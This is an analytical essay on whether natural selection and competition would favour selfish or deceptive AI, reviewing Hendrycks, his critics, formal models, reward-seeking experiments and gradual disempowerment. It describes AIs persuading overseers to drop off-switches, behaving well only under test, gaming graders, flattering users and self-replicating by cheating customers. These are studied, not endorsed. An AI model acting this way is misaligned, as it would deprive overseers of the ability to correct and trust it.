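Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. Companies start by using AIs for tasks such as writing emails, and adapt them to their own needs. They give each AI a goal and some limits, such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies change that limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their AIs usually behave like other companies' AIs but have more options, so they do slightly better.

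The size of the advantage matters a great deal. Suppose that breaking the law unnoticed raises profits by 50%, but only in one job out of a hundred. The less scrupulous AI then earns 0.5% more overall, and would need about 139 rounds of growth at that advantage to double its numbers relative to the others. An occasional fine or lost customer could easily cancel this gain.

In the story, managers at first check what their AIs produce. After months without mistakes, they stop checking to save money. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail now asks for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI does such open-ended tasks better if it has a bank account and can direct other AIs and hire and fire people. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind.

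Up to this point, the story closely resembles Critch's production web, and the AIs need no selfish traits. Then some AIs persuade their overseers that off-switches make the AIs less reliable. Others become so involved in power grids, finance or people's private lives that nobody can easily remove them. Eventually AIs design their own successors, and a generation may take only minutes. People could lose much of their influence in the first half of the story even if the second half never happened.

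### Why cooperation might leave people out

Evolution has also produced altruism, such as vampire bats feeding hungry neighbors and people helping strangers. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain it and argues that most of them would lead AIs to cooperate with each other rather than with people.

Animals and people may help others because they expect help in return, or because a good reputation will bring help from someone else. Hendrycks expects these incentives to protect people only while they have something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, he notes, because ravens can do little for them. But what people can offer depends on what they own and control as well as on their intelligence. An AI that needed electricity from a human-owned power station would have a reason to cooperate with the station's owners, even if they seemed much less intelligent than it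 was.

Another explanation is kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives spreads because the relatives often carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule says that selection favors helping if

**relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper**

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so under Hamilton's rule selection favors giving up one offspring only if a sibling gains more than two extra. If the rule carries over to software, two copies of the same AI have a relatedness of 1, and selection favors one helping the other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. The relatedness between an AI and a human is about zero, so no benefit to the human is large enough for selection to favor a sacrifice by the AI. Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.

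Groups whose members help each other may outcompete groups whose members don't. Hendrycks points out that chimpanzees can be generous within their own troop but vicious towards others. He expects groups made up entirely of AIs to outcompete groups that include humans once humans contribute nothing useful, just as a jury of adults would do better than one that included toddlers.

Competition between groups can also change the rules their members follow. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes how selection among groups can help explain why rules emerge that help the whole group succeed. In companies, working habits evolve within governance structures that people design. If the competing groups are companies that people own and govern, the most successful rules may keep AIs useful to people.

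Finally, Hendrycks answers the objection that more intelligent AIs might become more moral. He replies that people can rely on this only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, if those truths are good for humans, and if AIs act on them. If each of these three assumptions had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about a third. An AI that wanted to maximize total pleasure might conclude that people take up too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds.

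These are good reasons not to count on evolved kindness, but they don't show that kindness would be a serious handicap. An AI that used a tiny part of its resources to help people would fall behind its competitors very slowly, as Shulman had argued about space colonists.

### Motivations, constraints and institutions

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy and thinks people should combine them, because each has gaps.

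Hendrycks's first proposal is to design better motivations for AIs. This is difficult because agents find loopholes in whatever people reward. An AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to keep circling the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Hendrycks also worries about giving an AI a single moral theory. He suggests that it could simulate a "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. If utilitarians had 40% of the seats, and followers of Kant and of virtue ethics had 30% each, the Kantians might agree to support human wellbeing if the utilitarians agreed not to replace people.

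Good behavior in tests may not reveal an AI's motives. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Hendrycks therefore also wants constraints inside the AI, such as an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions even when nobody is watching. Researchers could also inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of harmful plans. Requiring the AI to always report its real beliefs would help, but selection might favor AIs that sincerely overrate their own benevolence.

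His third remedy is institutions. AIs with different goals could form a "Leviathan" that stops any one of them from seizing power, as early humans banded together against bullies. The Leviathan fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs collude against people. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to cooperate internationally to reduce competition. He would avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread.

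Selection makes it harder to estimate how well these remedies would work together. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous AIs, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if that one multiplies, its copies will get past the same safeguards. People would have to keep improving the safeguards faster than the AIs found ways around them.

### Can an AI want to survive if it never evolved?

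In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two go together in primates, they wrote, because intelligence helped our ancestors win status and reproduce, but AIs lack that history and so have no survival instinct. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry 2026) makes a similar case about the film computer that begs for its life.

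This is a good objection to the idea that every intelligent machine must want power, but Hendrycks's prediction doesn't depend on how AIs began. He compares an AI that people can easily switch off with one that would be very inconvenient to remove. If there are equal numbers of both, and each year people remove 20% of the first kind and 10% of the second, then after ten years 76% of the remaining AIs are the kind that is hard to remove. No AI in this example wants anything, and the sorting takes only one step. The advantage could disappear if customers learned to avoid AIs that are hard to remove.

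Another reply to Zador and LeCun, which doesn't involve selection, is that an agent has to survive to achieve its goals. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton makes this point, essentially Omohundro's, in Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026). In one case the article describes, however, a chatbot had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs, so its behavior is weak evidence for a general tendency to seek survival.

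### Three conditions or seven

Lewontin's conditions apply to so many things that knowing something meets them is little help in predicting what it will do. Hendrycks lists ten examples, including languages, car designs and musical genres, and suggests that fairer legal systems tend to survive. He explains that most of these things aren't agents, can't exist without people, or don't compete much with them. If so, the danger from AIs depends on what they can do and how much they rely on people, and the three conditions alone don't establish that AIs are dangerous.

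*The Selfish Machine* makes a related objection. It accepts that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but calls these a bare minimum, and argues that meeting them doesn't justify the conclusion that AIs will be selfish and deceptive. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, likewise argues that variation, heredity and selection are enough for limited but not open-ended evolution.

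Yudkowsky's seven conditions in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) are stricter than Hendrycks's, especially about inheritance. They require traits to last for many generations, while Hendrycks requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose selection adds one point to the average selfishness of a population in each generation, and the next generation keeps a fixed fraction of everything accumulated so far. The average then levels off at

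**limit = fraction kept ÷ (1 − fraction kept)**

If each generation keeps half, selfishness never rises more than one point above where it started. If it keeps 90%, the limit is nine points, and if it keeps 99%, the limit is 99 points.

Hendrycks emphasizes that millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But if each generation keeps only 90% of the gains made so far, the average is within 1% of its limit after about 44 generations, and millions more would do little to make up for the poor inheritance.

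To meet the 2007 conditions, Hendrycks would have to show that deceptive or controlling AIs keep spreading faster even after customers and regulators respond. He would also have to show that their successors reliably inherit these traits, even when a company trains a new model from scratch, and that this continues for many rounds.

Hendrycks would have much less to prove if he claimed only that companies that tell their AIs not to get caught could gain on more scrupulous ones through one-step selection. His warning that AIs will probably evolve ways around our best efforts to control them requires either cumulative selection or AIs that deliberately design successors able to evade control. If AIs designed their successors, the result would depend heavily on what the designing AIs wanted.

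### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why anyone would reach such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when biology and economics both have many.

Cowen argued that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Few people look for ruthless employees, so they may not want ruthless AIs either. Hendrycks partly allowed for this. His list of traits that help an AI spread begins with being useful, but the second is merely appearing useful. When people know less than the AI, they may reward it for telling them what they already believe.

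Cowen also wanted the model to include contracts that give an agent a reason to do what its employer wants. If an AI doesn't mind risk, its owner could charge it a fixed fee and let it keep the remaining profit. With a fee of $80, an AI that raised profits from $90 to $100 would keep the whole extra $10, giving it every reason to work well. This works only if the AI cares about payment and the owner can enforce the fee. It also gives the AI no reason to avoid harming anyone outside the contract.

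Cowen returned to the subject in the Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). He thinks consumers select mainly for usefulness and to some extent for flattery, so he considers the pressures on AI relatively benign. He makes an exception for armies, which will pay for models that are good at killing. But he expects armies to insist on obedience, so he worries more about evil or mistaken commanders than about the AIs.

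Cowen is right that the model should include buyers' choices. Whether those choices protect people depends on how well buyers can tell a helpful AI from one that only seems helpful.

### Formal models since 2023

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied this problem by modeling a market where machines make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. When a draft came out in October 2023, Cowen (2023) wrote in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title that "we finally have a model" of some of these claims.

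Suppose a machine can produce three units of output before it needs replacing. An efficient machine makes one copy of itself and two units of goods for people. A software error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they give both the same electricity, and the ratio of faulty machines to efficient ones grows 117-fold in fifty generations.

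The market can prevent this if buyers can read the software perfectly. Buyers then pay nothing for machines that make too many copies, so firms leave those machines unplugged rather than run them at a loss. Ely and Szentes show that an efficient economy can be stable in this case.

But any imperfection in what buyers can observe makes the efficient economy unstable. Suppose buyers measure how many copies each machine makes, with errors of up to 0.1 either way that become steadily rarer towards those limits. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gains 1% per generation on the efficient ones, but its reading is too high for an efficient machine only 0.5% of the time. A machine that makes 1.001 copies gains 0.1%, but its reading is too high only 0.005% of the time. As the excess shrinks, the chance of detection falls much faster than the advantage. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only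 more machines, leaving nothing for people to consume.

This result doesn't show how soon anything would happen. With an advantage of 0.1%, the faulty machines take nearly 700 generations to double relative to the others. People in the model can cut off electricity, but they can't rewrite the software or pass laws when goods start to run short. Cowen suggested adding to the model better contracts, rising costs as machines multiply, and faulty machines that spread at the expense of other machines. Ely and Szentes also note that their machines, unlike Hendrycks's, don't compete directly with people. Their model therefore supports the claim that markets can favor self-promoting AI, but not his whole argument.

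Harris's model of self-designing AIs addresses deception more directly. In this model, people allocate the computing power, and an AI's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. An AI that scores highly but designs poor successors therefore eventually loses out.

Harris then adds two assumptions. Fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. Good designs therefore never disappear, and the population's average fitness approaches the highest level it can reach. If people reward both real ability and successful deception, and fitness is the sum of the two rewards, selection maximizes both. Suppose ability is worth up to 10 points, deception is worth up to 3, and growth is proportional to the total. An AI with the maximum of both then grows 30% faster per generation than an equally able honest AI, so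 the ratio of its copies to the honest AI's increases about 14-fold in ten generations.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, so that AIs can't gain by fooling human judges. AIs might still find loopholes in the tests. The model assumes that ability and deception evolve independently, and that AIs neither communicate nor adapt to what people do. Harris notes that a single badly misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe even if nearly all AIs reached the highest fitness.

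## Whether AI systems are bred by people or selected by competition

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks by comparing AI systems to dogs. They accept that AI meets his three conditions for natural selection, but argue that people choose which AIs to copy and may choose docile ones. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they differ from each other, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet most dogs are friendly and obedient, because breeders want them that way and often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding.

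Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which covers breeding as well as selection in the wild, but then predicts selfishness, which they think only blind selection tends to produce. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the difference is crucial for predicting what the surviving AI systems will be like.

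Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select the AIs that kill most effectively. Boudry and Friederich would still call such weapons domesticated, but even an army has no use for a weapon that attacks its owner.

### What makes evolution more or less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich borrow a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Roughly, evolution is more Darwinian when:

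- copying is accurate but not perfect
- changes come in small steps, and small changes have small effects on success
- traits pass from parents to offspring, and not sideways between unrelated lines
- success depends on an individual's own traits and not on luck
- nobody with foresight designs the variants or chooses among them

Most computer viruses are a marginal case of natural selection, because some spread faster than others but they don't mutate. Empires are another, because they grow and shrink without producing clear offspring.

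AI development is also far from the standard case of natural selection. Engineers replace large parts of a system at once, companies borrow each other's ideas, and designers can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight, especially in choosing among variants. Even if the variation were random, people could keep only the results they wanted.

For Boudry and Friederich, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI counts as domesticated for now, because people decide which models to develop and release. An AI would "go feral" if it copied itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if feral AIs also varied and competed for money and computing power, they could evolve to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them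 off.

AIs might also plan their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect instinctive selfishness in that case, because the selection wouldn't be blind. But the AIs would plan for their own aims, which might not include human welfare, and AIs that compete to design other AIs could face the same pressure as human designers.

The two philosophers also think that natural selection is losing influence in general. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals, and people largely control how the livestock breed. Rich countries no longer have the high birth and death rates that drive selection. Hanson, by contrast, expects selection to return.

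In a shorter version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry writes that working with Friederich changed both their minds. Boudry now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich worries less about them, but still worries about other ways AI could cause a disaster.

### What breeders can't see

People can select only for traits they notice. Darwin made this point in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." The limitation is serious for neural networks because engineers can't read most of what happens inside them.

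Boudry and Friederich answer that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous, but what people wanted still guided it. However, an AI that behaves well only when it expects a test could go unnoticed for much longer than a poisonous potato, which soon makes someone ill.

An AI that understood what people were selecting for might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so selection doesn't account for how it became selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting its designers to select against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

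This is a good reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness. It is weaker if, as Christiano feared, training occasionally produces a selfish AI for some other reason, because selection would then only have to spread the trait. Harris's model of self-designing AIs shows how this could happen when people unknowingly reward deception.

Breeding may also leave old instincts in place. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and struggle in distress after thousands of years of domestication. He hopes AIs can have no survival instinct at all, and they have no wild ancestor to inherit one from. But language models can pick up similar habits from human text, so developers may have to remove them, as breeders do with animals.

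People who breed for one trait can unintentionally change others. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, controlling which ones reproduced and selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, as Soubki and colleagues recount, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. An AI system could likewise be fully domesticated and still acquire traits that nobody chose.

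### When the breeders compete

Companies that breed AIs also compete with each other, which might push them towards dangerous designs. Boudry and Friederich point to two industries where this didn't happen. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although some early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

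These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. But a plane crash is easy to see, investigators can usually find its cause, and the victims include the airline's customers. AI can do harm that is harder to notice and that falls on people other than the company's customers. El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive marketing and online disinformation, while the organization responsible may pay only if it is found legally liable.

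Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and can fail in so many ways, but argue that many uses will also bring many tests and safety rules, each putting pressure on AIs to behave well. This pressure helps only with behavior that the testers think of and can measure.

### Four borderline cases

Suppose a company tunes a chatbot on its users' ratings. Half its answers flatter the user and half are frank, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the frank ones. If each round of training makes the model imitate only the approved answers, the share of flattering answers rises to 54.5% after one round and 86% after ten. People control everything about this chatbot's reproduction, and no user asked for a flatterer. The problem is the flawed training target, since ratings only partly measure what users need.

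When a company keeps an old chatbot running because users have grown attached to it, one could say that the chatbot is manipulating people into preserving it. Boudry and Friederich consider the same kind of claim about cocker spaniels, that their genes "trick" breeders by producing cute puppies. They think describing it this way adds nothing, because the breeders' preferences already explain the breed.

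But they also accept that habits and beliefs that harm people, such as addictions and superstitions, can spread when people copy them without much thought. A chatbot that keeps lonely people talking without helping them is more like an addiction than like a dog bred to suit people. A company decides whether to keep the chatbot in either case, so control of reproduction doesn't distinguish the two. A better test is whether users would still want the chatbot after thinking about what it does to them.

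Boudry and Friederich think copying between firms makes evolution less Darwinian because it tangles the lines of descent. Copying does make it harder for selection to build complex adaptations, but it can spread a single dangerous design very quickly. If one firm in a hundred has the design and imitation doubles the number of firms using it each year, most firms will have it within six years. If nobody imitates it and the firms using it grow 10% faster per year than the others, it takes about 48 years to reach half the market.

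Each manager may understand the danger and still copy the design to avoid bankruptcy. The choice is deliberate, but it may lead to a result that every manager would have voted against. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can have unintended results of this kind. Their argument shows only that such results needn't include AIs with selfish instincts.

An AI agent that pays for its own computing comes closest to being selected by competition rather than bred by people. Suppose it earns $120 a month and spends $100 on its server, and starting a copy costs another $100. It can afford a copy every five months, and if each copy does the same, there are 16 agents after 20 months. A version that earns a sixth more, $140 a month, by cheating its customers has twice as much left to spend on copies. It can afford one every two and a half months, which makes 256 agents in the same time.

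Customers still choose which agents to hire, but nobody decides which ones should reproduce. If the company that rents out the servers has to approve each copy, people regain some control over the agents' reproduction, as they have with house cats.

In all four cases, people's safety depends on controlling reproduction, noticing the traits that matter, and being able to reject those traits without losing out to someone who accepts them.

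### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou tested what happens when an audience chooses between AI-written messages. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred.

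One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Another AI, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false claims and other faults. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful throughout.

The results for text feedback were:

| Task and fault | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with the fault before training | After training |
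|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also increased in both models. Llama's social media posts were the exception, becoming more truthful as they became more popular. Some errors were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone though the product description didn't mention the material, and another changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

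El and Zou's summary makes the results look more dramatic than the table does. It compares a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%.

The false claims can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if misleading pitches had won every time instead of half the time, they would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which Llama beat an even split. A company that could reliably detect misleading pitches could therefore train for persuasion, throw those pitches out and keep most of the gain. This favors Boudry and Friederich, because it suggests that the company would lose few sales by being honest.

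The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But this part of the study didn't test whether false claims caused that preference.

*Moloch's Bargain* is mainly evidence about training toward a flawed target, despite its title and its discussion of market competition. The two competing messages came from one model, and no firm or agent grew, went bankrupt or inherited anything from another. The study shows how a company could end up with a less truthful product. To show selection among companies, it would also need evidence that truthful companies lose business and shrink.

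### Traits that come along with success

Undesirable traits can spread even when the target is correct, as deference to wrong hints did in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. They also built a simpler version with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, some of which had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. In a larger language model, they tracked 15 internal features while the model learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, while those associated with wrong answers generally weakened. The changes predicted by the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

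Like Belyaev's foxes, these models acquired traits that nobody had selected for. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. This would make domestication more thorough, but developers would have to know which trait to look for.

One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that instead of the intended task. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and other organizations published a framework that predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can become dominant, even if it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough.

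An invented example shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each success raises a strategy's odds by 1%. With two kinds of task, a habit that works on only one of them gets 500 successes, and its odds rise 145-fold. With 100 kinds of task, it gets ten successes, and its odds rise by about 10%. Trying to please the grader works on every task, so its odds rise about 21,000-fold in both cases. If it starts out a thousandth as common as each specialized habit, it ends up still rarer with two kinds of task but about 19 times as common with 100.

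Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward-seeking, but doesn't always.

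Developers can also use the same process to strengthen good traits. OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that tested for truthfulness, concern for human welfare and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), then trained models to show these traits. The trained models did better than a baseline that used the same computing power on over 80% of more than 50 independent tests of alignment and good behavior.

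OpenAI's result is the best evidence here that people can breed AIs for docility and honesty. It doesn't show whether a company would keep paying for such training if its rivals saved money by skipping it.

### Selection among agents

The studies of training all concern selection among a single model's possible answers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* is the clearest recent experiment on selection among agents. The model behind its trading agents never changed, so training during the experiment can't have caused the bad traits that emerged.

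The comparison group with random copying matters because traits in a small population can spread by luck. Random copying makes the covariance in the Price equation zero on average. If a trait repeatedly becomes more common when copying depends on profit, but not when copying is random, selection is the likely cause.

These agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test because the experimenters controlled all the copying. But the experimenters selected only for profit, regardless of how the agents earned it. A company that ran thousands of agents and automatically copied the top earners would do the same, perhaps without realizing that it was breeding agents.

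### Could people and AI evolve together?

In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people and AI might come to depend on each other so heavily that they form a new kind of evolutionary individual, with natural selection acting on the two together.

Biology has precedents, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in 1995 as major transitions in evolution. For example, mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now reproduce only inside cells, and most complex cells couldn't live without them. If people and AI merged similarly, it would make little sense to ask which was breeding the other.

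One weakness of the comparison is that AI models don't pass down through families. Mitochondria usually pass from mother to child along with the rest of the cell, so they generally spread when the family does. Millions of unrelated people use the same AI model, and its developer can replace it overnight, so its success has little to do with how many children any user has. A company or army that keeps its own AI systems for decades, with staff who can't work without them, would be a better candidate for a combined individual.

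## Gradual disempowerment and institutions that no longer need people

People could control which AIs get copied as firmly as breeders control their dogs, and still lose their influence over the world. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued this in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A shorter version followed in July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the idea that society serves people largely because it needs them. Their premises are roughly these:

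1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can steer them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so because they can't function without people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and carriers of ideas.
2. AI will gradually become able to take over these roles.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that let it.
4. As economies, cultures and states come to depend less on people, they drift away from what people want.
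5. Drift in any one of them makes it harder for people to correct the others.
6. People could therefore lose their influence everywhere and for good. Because they need a lot of resources to live well, they might even die out.

### The economy and culture

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) describe how companies might stop needing staff. They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can pay $10,000 a year to rent an AI that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. At first, most companies would hire fewer beginners rather than fire anyone, but they would later use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs. Better systems would then replace managers, until only the top executives were left, or nobody at all. Drago and Laine call the last step their most speculative. They expect regulators, unions and skeptical investors to slow the process,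 but a company that kept its staff would risk losing to competitors that replaced theirs.

To see how this could reduce people's influence, suppose workers account for $60 of every $100 spent in an economy. Automation then raises total spending to $1,000 but cuts wages to $50. Workers have only a little less money, but companies now get 5% of their revenue from them, down from 60%, and have less reason to make what they want. Workers must also compete for land and electricity with whoever spends the other $950, so their $50 may buy much less than before. Whether humanity as a whole has lost influence depends on who spends that $950, and the paper's critics focus on this point.

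Culture changes as people copy some ideas, stories and habits and drop others. An idea used to run short of money and followers if it killed the people who adopted it or stopped them from working. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson criticizes most of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he thinks it makes a great point about culture, because this limit disappears once AI does the work.

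Suppose a movement harms its members so badly that it loses 10% of them each year and recruits only enough to replace 8%, so it shrinks by 2% a year. If AI-run accounts take over recruiting and raise that rate to 15%, the movement grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years, even though it harms its members as much as before.

Davidson still doubts that harmful ideas would win, because people who fell for them would visibly do badly and others would copy those who did well. If people had most of the money, they would also decide which culture to pay for. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want to pay for. He pointed out that low-paid people abroad who run anonymous political accounts already influence American debate, although they have almost no money. Copying people who do well seems to protect best against harms that show up within a few years, such as addiction,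 and less well against an idea whose harms appear only after most people have adopted it, such as the idea that AIs should own property.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point of the process, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but cites only one work, from 2014, for this. The original argument doesn't need a single entry point, since a loss of influence in any of the three systems could cause losses in the other two.

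### The state that lives on oil

The paper's best real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which get their income from a natural resource rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine based their essay on the same comparison, and its title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich states to neglect their people.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion a year on schools and clinics that raise its citizens' output by $4 billion. If it taxes that output at 30%, it gets $1.2 billion back, so even a selfish ruler would pay for them. If the government funds itself mainly from oil and taxes output at only 5%, it gets back $200 million, and a selfish ruler would rather save the $1 billion.

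Citizens also lose a way to press their demands. A general strike can bankrupt a government within months if taxes on citizens' work supply 90% of its budget, but if they supply only 10%, the ruler can wait for the strikers to run out of food.

AI could weaken people's position more than oil has. In an oil state, schooling still makes citizens more productive, so a ruler who wanted more revenue could invest in schools and tax the extra output. If AI did all the work better and more cheaply, schooling would add almost nothing to output, and no tax rate would recover its cost. An oil-rich ruler also needs human soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated security forces might not refuse.

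*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to governments that would tax AI capital instead of workers, and urges them to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public jobs and services. But Saudi citizens can't vote for a national government, so the comparison is better evidence that people may lose their say than that they will end up poor.

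Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. No country has yet shown what happens when a government stops needing its people.

### From lost wages to dependence on the state

People who lost their wages to automation could still live on dividends or public benefits, but both depend on the government to protect their property or to tax companies and pass the money on. If that income stopped, they might have nothing to live on, like a pensioner who loses a pension, because they couldn't replace it by working. Automation would put most people in this position just as the government came to need them less.

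Kulveit complains that people who study only one system tend to overlook such links. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post he published a few days after the paper, he describes circular conversations. When he says people may lose economic power, someone answers that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state may lose interest in its citizens, the answer is that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When he says culture may drift as well, people suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but relies on a system that AI would also be weakening.

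This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the other two systems as fixed. But it doesn't show that all three will fail, because the links between them could also work in people's favor. Davidson notes that people start out with money, votes and cultural influence, and asks why these wouldn't protect each other.

### Selection and lost bargaining power

The oil comparison is about bargaining power and has little to do with selection. Rulers of oil states could ignore their citizens because they didn't need them. Neglecting citizens didn't help these states spread across the world, and it may well have held them back.

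Selection explains why companies and states might replace people even if their leaders would rather not, because those that refuse fall behind. Selection may also have helped people in the past. Suppose that in the industrial age, states that look after their citizens grow by 3% a year and states that neglect them grow by 2%, because healthy and educated people work better. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the caring states have 73% of the total after a century. In the Price equation, the covariance between caring for people and growth is positive in this example.

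Automation could make that covariance negative. If the neglectful states now grow by 10% a year and the caring ones by 9%, the caring states' share takes about 107 years to fall back to half. A ruler who no longer needs the citizens could close the schools and clinics in the next budget. Loss of bargaining power can therefore harm citizens much faster than selection among states can.

Gradual disempowerment can also do damage without competition. A world government with automated farms, factories and police would have no rivals, but it would also have no practical need for its citizens. Bostrom's singleton would end the selection he worried about in 2004, but it would not solve this problem.

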